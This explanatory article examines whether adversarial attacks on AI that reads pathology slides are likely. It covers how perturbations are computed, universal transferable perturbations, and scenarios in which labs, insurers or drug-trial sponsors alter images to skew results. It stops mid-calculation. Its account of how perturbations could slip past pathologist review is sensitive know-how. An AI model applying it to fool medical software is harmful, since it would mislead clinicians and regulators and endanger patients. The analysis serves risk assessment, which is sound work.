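# How likely are adversarial attacks on AI systems that read pathology slides?

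## How AI reads pathology slides and what counts as an attack

Histopathology is the study of disease in thin slices of tissue, traditionally under a microscope. Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues note in *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (2026), a review of the AI products on the market, that it remains the gold standard for diagnosing and classifying cancers such as prostate and breast cancer. Some laboratories now scan their slides and run AI software on the scans to find tumours, grade them or estimate how a patient will fare. Researchers have shown in experiments that this software, like other image classifiers, can make mistakes when someone adds a faint, specially computed pattern to the image. These experiments don't settle whether anyone does this, or will do it, to a laboratory with real patients, and people who argue about that question often mean different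 things by "attack" and "likely".

### From biopsy to report

Suppose a urologist takes a needle biopsy of a man's prostate. Technicians fix the tissue, embed it in wax, cut very thin slices and stain them. The most common stain is haematoxylin and eosin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. In most American laboratories, a pathologist then examines the glass slide under a microscope, and no one makes a digital image of it.

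A digital laboratory first scans the slide to make a whole-slide image, a very large digital picture of the slide. In a typical case from *Artificial Intelligence in Digital Pathology* (Giovagnoli and Giansanti, 2021), a piece of tissue 20 by 15 millimetres, scanned at a quarter of a micrometre per pixel, gives an image of about 80,000 by 60,000 pixels, or about 15 gigabytes of data.

The scanner sends this file to the image archive, or PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores it and passes it on to viewers and other programs. A separate database, the laboratory information system, holds the patient's identity, the specimen number and eventually the report. The software that manages the images often connects directly to that database, according to *The Rise of AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. Pathology archives have mostly developed separately from the rest of the hospital's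 imaging, but this has begun to change. Healthcare in Europe's *From slides to PACS* (2026) describes how Michigan Medicine became the first US health system to connect a pathology archive, built on the common DICOM image standard, to its radiology archive and hospital-wide imaging network. This connection lets clinicians open a slide from the patient's electronic record, but it also increases the number of systems from which an intruder might reach an image.

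The AI software works on a copy from the archive. A whole-slide image is usually too large for a model to process in one go, so the software discards the empty glass and cuts the tissue into small squares, or patches. At 256 pixels a side, the slide above would make about 73,000 patches if nobody threw the background away. A feature extractor then turns each patch xᵢ into a list of numbers, zᵢ = f(xᵢ), that summarises its shapes and textures. In current research systems the extractor is usually a pathology foundation model, a large model trained on many slides whose features other programs can reuse. Next comes aggregation. In one common design a small network gives each patch a weight aᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and the summary of the slide is the weighted sum

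z = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₙzₙ.

A classifier turns z into a score, which the software compares with a threshold. The threshold can depend on the site. Matzko and colleagues report that the products Galen Prostate and MSIntuit each need about 30 local cases or slides for calibration.

Not all commercial products are built this way. Galen Second Read, from the Israeli company Ibex, was developed from an ensemble of three convolutional networks, an older type of image model, so a weakness found in a research foundation model may not carry over to it. Whatever the design, the pathologist gets a score, a label or a heatmap over the tissue, looks at the slide, and signs a report in the laboratory information system. The urologist or oncologist works from that report.

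### How many laboratories use such software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised very few of these products. Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026), a consultancy's tally of FDA records up to 28 April 2026, lists 51 AI devices in pathology-related categories, but most classify blood cells or interpret molecular tests. Only seven read whole-slide images, and four of these are stain-scoring systems from 2004 to 2009. The other three are Paige Prostate (2021), Galen Second Read (January 2025) and ArteraAI Prostate (July 2025). Matzko and colleagues count four modern products because they include Hologic's Genius Cervical AI, which reads cell smears, not tissue.

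The FDA cleared one more, ArteraAI Breast, six days after the consultancy's cut-off, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). In August Leica Biosystems announced clearance of AI-assisted software that checks the quality of scans but does not make diagnoses, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products* (2026). *A quantitative study of pathologists' perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system* reports that, at the end of 2024, radiology accounted for 76% of the AI devices the FDA had authorised and pathology for under 0.5%.

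More products carry the CE mark, which allows sale in Europe. Matzko and colleagues discuss at least nine, but the real number is probably higher. Europe's public device database is still under development, so they had to find products through web searches and article references. Device lists in Europe and the United States also leave out software that a hospital builds for its own use. In the United States, such software has not needed FDA authorisation.

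Surveys do little to fill the gap because they mostly cover scanning, not AI. The College of American Pathologists' *How Many Practices are Using Digital Pathology?* (2026) reports a 2025 poll of 378 practice leaders, which found that 26% of practices digitise slides and that 57% of those (15% of all practices) use the scans for primary diagnosis. The survey seeks one answer per practice, according to the college's *Practice Surveys* page, so a large academic department counts the same as a small private group. Academic hospitals digitise more than other practices, so the share of American slides that are scanned may be higher than the share of practices that have a scanner. Growth is hard to judge because the earlier figures, 20% in 2022 and 28% in 2024, come from a different survey by the college, reported in *Download CAP's Latest Pathology Workforce and Economic Trends*.

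There is less data from other countries. *Digital Pathology in South Africa* reports that, of 71 histopathologists, 22% used digital pathology in routine diagnosis and 3% used it every day. In Britain, the Royal College of Pathologists was still asking its members in 2026 how they use digital pathology and AI, in a consultation that Angharad Davies announced for the college.

The population at risk is therefore small. About a quarter of American practices have scans on which in-house software could run, and nobody knows how many of those practices use such software.

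### Products that assist and products that steer treatment

The harm a wrong output could do depends on who acts on it. The table combines descriptions from Matzko and colleagues, Innolitics, and *What practicing pathologists and oncologists should know* (Montezuma, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), an article on AI tests that guide the choice of drug.

| Product | Status | Output | What rests on it |
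|---|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate | FDA, 2021 | Regions of a prostate biopsy suspicious for cancer | The pathologist's diagnosis |
| Galen Second Read | FDA, 2025 | Cancer alerts on prostate cases | Whether a pathologist looks again |
| MSIntuit | CE mark | Colorectal tumours unlikely to have microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair fault | Whether the tumour gets a confirmatory test |
| Lunit SCOPE PD-L1 | CE mark | Share of tumour cells that carry the PD-L1 protein | Choice of immunotherapy |
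| ArteraAI Prostate | FDA, 2025 | Prognosis and likely benefit from hormone-suppressing therapy | How intensively to treat |
| ArteraAI Breast | FDA, 2026 | Risk group in early hormone-receptor-positive cancer | Chemotherapy or gentler treatment |
| TROP2 QCS | FDA breakthrough designation, which is not an approval | Measurement of the TROP2 protein in lung cancer | Eligibility for one specific drug |

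With purely assistive products, a pathologist reads the same tissue and often disagrees with the software. In one study of Galen Second Read, the software raised cancer alerts on 1,733 of 4,385 cases that pathologists had called benign, and only 128 needed revision. Pathologists who use such a tool are used to disregarding its output.

Montezuma and colleagues class nearly all the AI tools now on sale as adjuncts to the pathologist. They distinguish these from companion diagnostics, tests whose result decides whether a patient may receive a particular drug. Their main example of a companion diagnostic is TROP2 QCS, which measures how much of the TROP2 protein's stain is in the membrane of each tumour cell, something no human can measure by eye. In one trial, 32.7% of the lung cancer patients it selected responded to the drug, compared with 10.3% of the others. It has not reached routine care,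 and Roche's *Computational Pathology as the Next Generation of Companion Diagnostics* (2026) still labelled a TROP2 algorithm "RUO", for research use only, in August.

The line between adjunct and companion diagnostic doesn't quite match the harm an attack could do, because adjuncts can also affect treatment. ArteraAI Prostate counts as an adjunct, yet treatment guidelines are beginning to include it. According to Medical Device Network, a low score from ArteraAI Breast makes a patient a better candidate for endocrine therapy without chemotherapy. Nobody can tell from the slide that a ten-year risk estimate is wrong, whereas a pathologist can see a tumour that software missed.

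### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen in order to make a model give a wrong output. In the version that most concerns pathology, the attacker starts from a genuine image x and adds a pattern of small changes δ, the perturbation:

x' = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. A larger ε makes an attack stronger and easier to see. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, one step of an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets ε at 20. If its pixels run from 0 to 255, as the figure suggests, that is about 0.08 on the same scale.

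Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a model's score were a weighted sum of pixel values, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. An attacker who knew the weights could raise every pixel value with a positive weight by ε and lower every one with a negative weight by ε, which would raise the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). Each term is tiny, but a colour patch of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 of them, and they all add to the score. Real networks are not weighted sums, but close to any given image they behave enough like one that the method still works in short steps. At each step, the attacker calculates which direction of change for each pixel value most increases the model's error, moves the values a little that way, and trims any total change that exceeds ε.

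That calculation requires the model's parameters, and an attack made with full knowledge of them is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't use the parameters, but may send the model many images and observe its outputs, or may compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors on many different images, so the attacker doesn't need the patient's slide in advance. Wang and colleagues tested whether a universal perturbation could transfer. They searched for a single δ that, across a large set of patches, made a foundation model's features for x + δ as different as possible from its features for x. The pattern they computed on one model cut another's accuracy at classifying tissue patches from 97% to 26%. It did not push the models toward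 any particular wrong answer, as an attacker who wants a specific false diagnosis would need it to.

"Black-box" describes what the attacker knows about the model and does not imply that the attacker works from outside the hospital. Somebody still has to add δ to the image, which requires write access, the ability to change a file.

### Four kinds of event

A crafted perturbation is easy to confuse with other things that go wrong in a laboratory. Even Matzko and colleagues' review lists adversarial attacks alongside phishing and AI hallucinations as cyber threats, though a hallucination doesn't require an attacker.

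In a crafted perturbation, someone computes a pattern to fool a model and adds it to an image, hoping that people won't notice it. Crude tampering requires no knowledge of AI. Someone swaps one patient's image for another's, changes the label that links a slide to a patient, or pastes in part of someone else's tumour. This would also mislead a human reader, and it works just as well on a digital laboratory that doesn't use AI. A general cyberattack, such as ransomware that encrypts the hospital's files, is usually done for money. It can stop diagnosis altogether without producing any false results, and whether the laboratory uses AI makes little difference to the attacker.

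Accidental artefacts such as pen marks on the glass, air bubbles, folded tissue and poor focus are not attacks, but they do change what a model computes. MSIntuit's developers built in a slide check for this reason. Some of the blurred regions it caught were invisible to pathologists, and the software performed worse without it. Laboratories therefore already deal with accidental, unnoticeable image changes that degrade AI results.

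The difference between an artefact and an adversarial example depends on intent, which image files don't record. A pen mark that a technician leaves on the glass is an artefact, but the same mark is an adversarial example under the definition above if the person who drew it knew that it confuses the software.

### Three meanings of "likely"

A claim that attacks on pathology AI are likely can mean that an attack would probably work if somebody tried it, that people try it often, or that it often harms patients. The three quantities are linked. Write λ for the attack rate, the number of attempts per laboratory per year; s for the chance that an attempt changes the software's output as intended; and h for the chance that a changed output goes on to harm a patient, past the pathologist and any repeat tests. Then the expected number of harmful attacks per laboratory per year is

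H = λ × s × h.

As an illustration, if s = 0.9 and h = 0.1, one attempt per laboratory per year would harm a patient about once in 11 laboratory-years, and one attempt per thousand laboratory-years would do so about once in 11,000. Laboratory experiments measure s, usually under conditions that favour the attacker. They help assess exploitability, which is how easily someone could use a weakness, whatever the chance that anyone tries. They give no information about λ. Wang and colleagues call their universal perturbation "a practical and consequential threat" on the basis of accuracy figures.

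The disagreement is mostly about λ. Some argue that hospitals should expect attacks, because someone could gain from a false pathology result and the software has been shown to be vulnerable. Others argue that anyone able to alter a slide image will choose an easier way to get what they want, such as editing the report or holding the whole laboratory to ransom.

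## The case that attacks should be expected: who would gain from a false result

The main argument for expecting attacks comes from Samuel Finlayson, then an MD–PhD student at Harvard and MIT, and his colleagues. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) addressed computer scientists, who were then thinking more about attacks on self-driving cars than on hospitals. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, made the case to doctors and policymakers. Both papers begin with how American medicine is paid for, rather than with hackers.

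### From billing codes to images

American insurers pay hospitals and doctors largely according to codes for diagnoses and procedures, and the code on a claim can decide whether the insurer pays and how much. The country spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016. Before paying, insurers often want proof of the diagnosis from a gold-standard test, which for many cancers is a biopsy. Finlayson and his co-authors say little about pathology, but their argument applies to it better than to most kinds of imaging, because much expensive treatment starts with a pathologist's report.

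Medical fraud is already common. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that it cost up to $272 billion in 2011. Some of it is crude, but much consists of small distortions. Some providers upcode, which means billing for a more expensive service related to the one they performed. Some doctors exaggerate how long a patient was under anaesthesia. Other practices are not clearly fraudulent. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors on its website not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It suggested billing for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor has chosen the codes to get a particular output from the system that checks claims, and that system increasingly uses machine learning.

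Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine an arms race that moves fraud from codes to images. An insurer refuses to pay for removing a mole until a melanoma classifier has examined a photograph of it. Dishonest dermatologists respond by sending photographs of other patients' moles. The insurer then brings in human auditors, or software that checks whether the photograph belongs to the patient. The dermatologists then submit the patient's own photograph, with a perturbation that makes the classifier call the mole malignant. In this scenario, they turn to perturbations because the insurer has blocked cruder fraud, even if they would have preferred it.

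Retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, according to the 2018 preprint, so the insurer's new checks could use software to compare an image with the patient's older ones or search past submissions for duplicates. A perturbed image would pass both checks because it comes from the right patient and still shows that patient's anatomy. A careful fraudster would also perturb only borderline cases, on which experts disagree. An auditor who thought a mole looked benign couldn't tell a manipulated result from an honest difference of opinion.

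Hospitals would also be slow to fix the problem. As recently as 2013, most American hospitals coded diagnoses with a system published in 1978, although its successor had existed since 1990. Finlayson and colleagues infer that weaknesses in medical software will last for years after someone finds them.

To show that the attacks were technically possible, they built three classifiers and fooled all of them. The classifiers looked for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in photographs of skin. None of the images were pathology slides. In 2019 they wrote that advanced attacks of this sort had "yet to be found in the health care context".

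The point about identity checks is weaker in pathology. Two photographs of one retina show the same blood vessels, but two biopsies taken a year apart contain different tissue, so an auditor can't lay one image over the other to check that they came from the same patient. A search for duplicates would still work. But if swapped slides are harder to catch than swapped retinal photographs, a fraudster can keep swapping them for longer and has less reason to learn about perturbations.

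### The authors' own test

Finlayson (2019) later suggested, in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, that one can tell where the argument applies by asking whether the person who sends data to a system and the person who runs its algorithm have mismatched incentives. He wrote that in many settings they may not.

A hospital that runs AI on its own slides to help its own pathologists usually has nothing to gain from a false result. It makes the image, runs the software and relies on the result, so it would only mislead itself by fooling the model. Most of the products now on sale work this way. An individual employee might still have a private motive.

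Finlayson also argued that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, however they obtained it. He thought that many doctors who would never submit a faked image would feel comfortable rotating or rescaling a real one, or picking whichever of several images gave them the best chance. Pathology offers many opportunities to do this, because one block of tissue yields many sections, and a technician can cut deeper, stain again or scan again. A laboratory that ran several scans of the same tumour through a model and submitted the one with the most convenient score would, by this definition, have produced an adversarial example without altering any of the images.

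The argument is most plausible when the attack consists of picking favourable slides, which requires no knowledge of the model beyond its outputs and does not look like forgery. But calling this an attack stretches the word well beyond the computed noise patterns in the laboratory studies, so evidence that people pick favourable slides would not be evidence that anyone perturbs them.

### Laboratories and clinics that bill

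A pathology laboratory cuts, stains, scans and stores the slide, so it has complete control over the image. It can also gain from a false result, because a wrong diagnosis of cancer leads to further tests that it is paid for. A clinic that operates on its own patients is also paid for the surgery.

The closest precedent in the 2018 preprint is the case of a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than three thousand unnecessary surgical procedures. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that if an insurer had required an AI reading of each skin image, a doctor like this could have used perturbations to pass the check and keep operating. The case is good evidence that a doctor will harm patients for money on a large scale, but weaker evidence that one would tamper with images, because the fraud as they describe it consisted of needless operations. Their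 other examples, hospitals that inflate costs and physicians who bill at the highest allowable rate over 90% of the time, don't involve images either.

A dishonest laboratory today is in much the same position as that dermatologist. The signed report supports the claim for payment, and a pathologist who wants a false diagnosis can write one. Neither the diagnosis nor the payment depends on the AI output alone. Fooling the laboratory's own software would help only if someone later compared the software's output with the report.

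That would change if insurers ran the software or insisted on seeing its output. A case like the mole story could then arise with MSIntuit, which makes the confirmatory test for a DNA-repair fault unnecessary for some colorectal tumours. Suppose an insurer agreed to pay for that test only when the software could not rule the fault out. A laboratory that sold the test would then want the software not to rule the fault out, and the same laboratory would make the images, so the answer to Finlayson's question would clearly be yes.

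It is unclear whether any insurer has such a rule. In 2019 Finlayson could find no insurer or regulator that used image recognition to approve anything, so he thought attacks on imaging systems were not very realistic yet. He expected this to change as the FDA authorised more products, and his search doesn't show what insurers do in 2026. Insurers in 2019 were already using machine learning to make first-pass decisions on claims from billing codes, and some had started to run language software on doctors' notes, so a provider that wanted to game an algorithm could do it with text.

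The 2018 preprint also describes a case where the insurer is the attacker. If official guidelines required the insurer to cover eye surgery whenever a model confirmed diabetic disease, it could perturb mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations. This scenario fits pathology poorly, because the laboratory has the slide and the insurer normally sees only the report. An insurer that did run the model could reduce positive results more easily by setting a stricter threshold.

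### Sponsors of drug trials

The prediction about drug trials has held up better. Finlayson and colleagues expected regulators to accept endpoints measured by algorithms, and thought that companies might then "put their thumb on the scale". They point to the revenue at stake, which one study put at a median of $1.67 billion per cancer drug about four years after approval. In the *Science* article, they also suggest that some researchers might perturb the images to rescue a borderline result for a drug they believe would save lives.

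Regulators now accept AI-assisted scores from pathology slides in trials for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a severe form of fatty liver disease that can lead to cirrhosis and liver cancer. These trials often rely on liver biopsies, which pathologists score for fat (0–3), inflammation (0–3), swollen liver cells, or ballooning (0–2), and scarring, or fibrosis (0–4). PathAI's tool AIM-NASH proposes these scores from whole-slide images. In its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted the tool both for deciding which patients may enter a trial and for measuring the outcome. The FDA (2025) followed in December 2025, calling it the first AI drug development tool the agency had qualified.

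Both agencies keep a pathologist in charge, so no decision formally rests on the AI's output alone. The FDA makes pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation and requires them to look at the slide as well as the AI's scores before accepting or rejecting the scores.

The AI tool's score can strongly influence a trial's result even when a pathologist checks it. Under the workflow that EMA reviewed, the pathologist accepts the tool's score if their own reading is within one point of it. A difference of two points sends the slide to a second pathologist. If a trial counts a fall of one fibrosis stage as an improvement, the accepted difference is as large as the effect the trial is trying to measure. According to EMA, the tool also lets one expert do what currently takes a consensus of three independent pathologists, so fewer people examine each slide.

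The agency saw the risk that trials would rely mainly on the AI's scores, although its concern was bias, not tampering. It advised drug developers to plan analyses that compare the drug's effect on slides scored by the AI with its effect on rejected slides, which people score. But so few slides have been rejected so far that the comparison would show little.

Pathology evidence from MASH also supports the claim that tampering can go unnoticed in borderline cases. Agreement between pathologists is only poor to moderate on inflammation and ballooning, and better but still imperfect on fat and fibrosis. This disagreement is why the tool is attractive, but it also means that a score one point away from a second opinion would not be surprising.

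Whether a drug trial meets its main endpoint can depend on how the biopsies are scored. A phase 2 trial called WAYFIND tested a combination of three drugs in patients with MASH cirrhosis. It missed its main fibrosis endpoint when pathologists scored the biopsies by hand and met it with AI-assisted scoring, according to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, the vendor's own account. Nothing about this suggests manipulation, but a company with a drug at that stage has an obvious interest in how the slides are read.

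An attacker could change a trial's result by altering few images, but would need to know which patients are taking the drug. Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo, and fibrosis improves by one stage in 20 patients in each group, so the drug has had no effect. Someone then alters the follow-up images of 15 more patients on the drug so that the tool scores each of them one stage lower. The result becomes 35 improvements against 20, a gap that chance alone would produce only about once in 50 trials. But blinded trials hide who is taking the drug from the people running them. Someone who altered the images of 15 patients in each group would get 35 against 35, and the drug would still appear to have no effect. The attacker also has to move each score by one stage in a chosen direction, whereas the universal perturbation that Wang and colleagues computed only scrambled the output.

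Several people handle the images. An accredited laboratory scans the slides, always on the same model of scanner, and staff upload the files to PathAI's cloud platform. PathAI has locked its AI model so that it doesn't change during a trial. This consistency makes the scores more reproducible, but it would also give an attacker an unchanging system to target. A sponsor usually hires the people who hold the files, so it could influence the files without holding them itself.

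This is the clearest case where the answer to Finlayson's question is yes, with one adjustment. The mismatch that matters is between the people who supply the image and the people who rely on the result. The sponsor wants the drug to succeed. PathAI runs the model, but it works for drug companies and has no special reason to want a drug to fail. The regulator is the party that needs the true answer, and it neither supplies the images nor runs the software.

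A clinic that recruits patients could have a separate motive if the sponsor pays it for each patient enrolled. The clinic would then gain when a biopsy that falls just short of the entry criteria scores one point higher, even if it doesn't know who will get the drug.

Finlayson and colleagues cite no case of a sponsor manipulating trial images, with or without AI, and rest this part of their argument on the money at stake. A sponsor also has a lot to lose, since discovery would probably end the drug's prospects. PathAI has also told the EMA that it will track how often pathologists disagree with the tool by one or two points and investigate any marked shift.

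Reliance on the tool is just beginning. ConsultantLive's *Pemvidutide Shows Continued Antifibrotic Activity* reports that the FDA was open to the biotechnology company Altimmune using PathAI's tool in a planned phase 3 trial, the kind meant to support approval, of its MASH drug pemvidutide. Altimmune (2026) had started the trial, named PERFORMA, by August. In 2018, algorithmic endpoints in such trials were still a prediction. Now a company intends to use the tool in one, though this doesn't establish that the drug's approval will depend on the tool's scores.

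### Companies whose drugs depend on a tissue test

An AI output comes closest to determining treatment on its own in companion diagnostics. The leading example is TROP2 QCS, the lung cancer test that selects patients for the drug datopotamab deruxtecan. A pathologist can check that the tissue is adequate and the stain has worked, but cannot check the score.

That score matters a great deal to the drug's makers. Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca outlines AI-enabled TROP2 biomarker strategy for Daiichi ADC* describes a retrospective analysis of a phase 3 trial. In patients whose tumours tested positive, the drug cut the risk of progression or death by 43% compared with chemotherapy. In patients who tested negative, the risk was 16% higher than with chemotherapy. Median time without progression was 6.9 months with the drug against 4.1 with chemotherapy in the positive group, and 2.9 against 4.0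 in the negative group. The test could make a drug with unimpressive overall results useful for some patients.

A company that sells the drug for years has good reason to want the test to be accurate. False positives would increase sales at first, but the extra patients would come from the group that did worse on the drug than on chemotherapy. As their results came in, they would reduce the benefit that justified the test.

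The company controls the algorithm but not the images used in routine care, which hospital laboratories would make. According to Roche, which is developing the test with AstraZeneca, the test uses AstraZeneca's own scoring platform. The company can therefore propose a cut-off and defend it to regulators. It would have most room to cheat during a retrospective analysis, when it may hold the images, the algorithm and the patients' outcomes together. Even then it wouldn't need an adversarial attack, because it could try many cut-offs and report the best. A new trial that fixed the cut-off in advance would expose a cut-off that had worked only by luck.

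Finlayson's question is about someone else, the doctor whose patient falls just below the threshold. The *Science* article describes a similar case, in which a physician is sure that a patient needs oxycodone but an insurer's risk model would block the prescription, so the physician types in codes or phrases chosen to get it approved. An oncologist with few treatments left to offer might feel the same way about a patient whose tumour narrowly tests negative. The oncologist would gain no money, and might sincerely believe that the test was wrong. There is a partial precedent in billing, where Finlayson cites research suggesting that a sizeable group of physicians think they have to manipulate claims to provide good care. But an oncologist wouldn't need to perturb anything, because asking the laboratory to test another piece of the tumour is ordinary medicine, and the patient may qualify if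 that piece scores higher.

There is little to attack for now because the TROP2 test is not yet in routine care. More such tests may follow. Montezuma and colleagues report that the same approach has shown promise for HER2, another protein that guides cancer treatment. Doctors already use ArteraAI's risk scores, but they weigh them with other evidence, and no rule makes the scores the sole condition for receiving a drug.

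### Rivals, extortionists and people who want to do harm

The remaining candidates don't normally handle slides as part of their work, so they would have to break in or recruit an insider. Finlayson and colleagues wrote mainly about parties that already exchange data, and they give no precedents for outsiders like these.

A company that sells competing software might gain if a rival's product began to make mistakes. A product that keeps raising false alarms loses customers even if pathologists catch the errors and no patient comes to harm. Any wrong answer would do, so the kind of perturbation that Wang and colleagues computed would suit this attack. A drug company might similarly want a competitor's trial to fail. This sabotage is easier to design than a sponsor's fraud because random errors in both groups of patients blur a real difference between them, so the saboteur doesn't need to know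 who is taking the drug. But the saboteur would be committing a serious crime for an uncertain gain, because a competitor's failed trial doesn't guarantee anyone else's success.

An extortionist would earn nothing from an unnoticed perturbation until they revealed it. They could then threaten the laboratory by claiming that some of its AI results are false and that only they know which. This could work even where the AI only assists, because the laboratory would have to find out which reports had relied on a false result. But the laboratory could usually rescan the glass slides and rerun the software, which limits what it would pay. The extortionist could also make the same threat without changing any images, if the evidence of a break-in was convincing.

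Someone who wanted to harm a particular patient would need the false result to go unnoticed by everyone who handled the case. With an assistive product, the pathologist also looks at the tissue and may see a tumour that was hidden from the software. A false risk score would be more likely to go unnoticed, but it would shift the choice of treatment and might do no harm. Finlayson himself dismissed the idea of a malicious doctor who manipulates cancer diagnoses, saying "There's way more effective ways to kill a person" (Axios, *A blind spot for medical AI*, 2019).

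A hostile government or political group might attack a whole health system to frighten patients or make doctors distrust their tools. It wouldn't need any particular false diagnosis, or even an AI whose output decides the diagnosis. Public discovery would help it, because news that someone had altered cancer images would cause alarm even if pathologists had caught every error. The incentives that Finlayson and colleagues describe come from payment and drug approval, so they don't help us judge how likely such an attacker is.

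## The case that attackers will choose simpler means

Finlayson himself made some of the best arguments against his scenario. In the 2019 FAQ, he wrote that adversarial attacks were nowhere near his biggest concern about AI in medicine. He worried more about models that are used on patients unlike those in their training data, rely on misleading signals or discriminate. He wrote that attacks on imaging systems were not "that realistic today", and he thought it unlikely that people would hack diagnostic software to hurt someone. He pointed out that pacemaker hacks had existed for more than a decade, yet he saw few people who wanted to carry them out.

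The pacemaker comparison is relevant to attacks motivated by malice. It is less useful for judging the risk of attacks for profit, such as billing fraud or tampering with drug trials, because nobody makes money by attacking a stranger's pacemaker.

His main reason for doubt about fraud was that no insurer or regulator seemed to use image recognition for approvals, but this is out of date. Regulators have accepted PathAI's tool, and some dental insurers now use AI that reads X-rays. MIT EECS's *Taking the guesswork out of dental care with artificial intelligence* lists Guardian and Delta Dental among the users of Overjet, software that marks cavities and measures bone loss. According to Dentistry33's *Overjet launches the next evolution of Insurance Intelligence Platform*, Overjet's AI automatically approves claims that meet an insurer's guidelines. Finlayson and his colleagues imagined a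 similar arrangement for moles.

He also doubted that many doctors would be willing to send in a perturbed image but unwilling to send a picture of somebody else's disease. That doubt still seems reasonable, because computing a perturbation is just as deliberate as sending a fake.

### What attackers of other AI systems do

Computer security has more experience with people who try to fool AI for money. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that these people mostly use simple tricks. The gradient in the title is the main calculation in a white-box attack. The team, which included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then looked at three cases in detail.

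One was a commercial detector that uses deep learning to recognise phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, so human experts had to sort them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tactics that phishers have known for decades, and no sign that anyone had computed a gradient.

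This sample contains only pages on which the detector was unsure, but a good adversarial example can make a model confident in the wrong answer. When Finlayson and colleagues attacked their three medical classifiers with faint white-box perturbations, the average confidence in the wrong diagnoses was 100%. A phishing page of that quality would have passed the detector without ever reaching the experts. Apruzzese and his co-authors don't claim to have ruled such attacks out. They wrote on their conference poster, "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!"

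Their second case was Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The upper layers, which don't always use machine learning, stop most attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Deep learning matters mainly in the last layer, which few messages reach. The filter's response is delayed and combines several layers, so spammers may not learn what stopped them. Few malicious actions get through, and those that do take a huge effort. The researchers infer that experiments on a lone model miss most of the obstacles attackers face in a whole system. A pathology laboratory also has layers, including a person who looks at the tissue.

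The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that an attacker's time matters more than the number of queries, which is what researchers usually count. They also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

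Researchers in neighbouring fields still take this view. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It relies on Apruzzese for this claim, so it adds little independent support.

However, attackers may still target the model without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. The contest teams also probed their detector hundreds of times. The security evidence is therefore a stronger reason to doubt attacks that use mathematically computed noise than attacks that use trial and error.

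### Choosing among routes

Raff, Benaroch and Farris apply the same reasoning to cancer images in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a paper from a 2025 conference on AI and ethics. They argue that altering an image undetected, with full knowledge of the model, takes considerably more effort than changing the patient's record to the same effect. They add that attackers who target hospitals concentrate on ransomware because an adversarial attack would take a lot of work for little gain.

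The paper is mainly about whether to pay for defences. Robust models, which resist perturbations, are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Write A for the accuracy of the ordinary model, z for the accuracy that the robust one gives up, and p for the fraction of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only when

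z < pA.

If a model is 95% accurate and attackers alter 1% of its inputs, a robust replacement can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it does more harm than it prevents. If they alter one slide in 100,000, the limit falls below a thousandth of a point. Even if a malicious error did 100 times as much harm as an accidental one, the limit at that rate would be about a tenth of a point.

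If attacks are rare, this is a strong case against sacrificing accuracy, but p is an assumption. Raff and colleagues used their own judgement to set it near zero for white-box attacks. They call attacks by people with partial or minimal knowledge of the model "realistic", but they also expect fewer attacks on models used only within an organisation, as most pathology products are.

One of their cases resembles the insurance scenario. A Chinese government tax office used facial recognition to validate invoices, and fraudsters obtained $77 million by fooling the system with stolen photographs that they animated with deepfake software. So people do attack image-reading AI when it controls money, but these attackers impersonated someone else instead of perturbing their own picture. *Jekyll* (2021) explores a medical version of such forgery, in which a generative model produces a false medical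 image that, if convincing, could mislead the doctor as well as the software.

An attacker's choice among such routes can be put as a calculation. Each route has a value

V = qG − c − dL,

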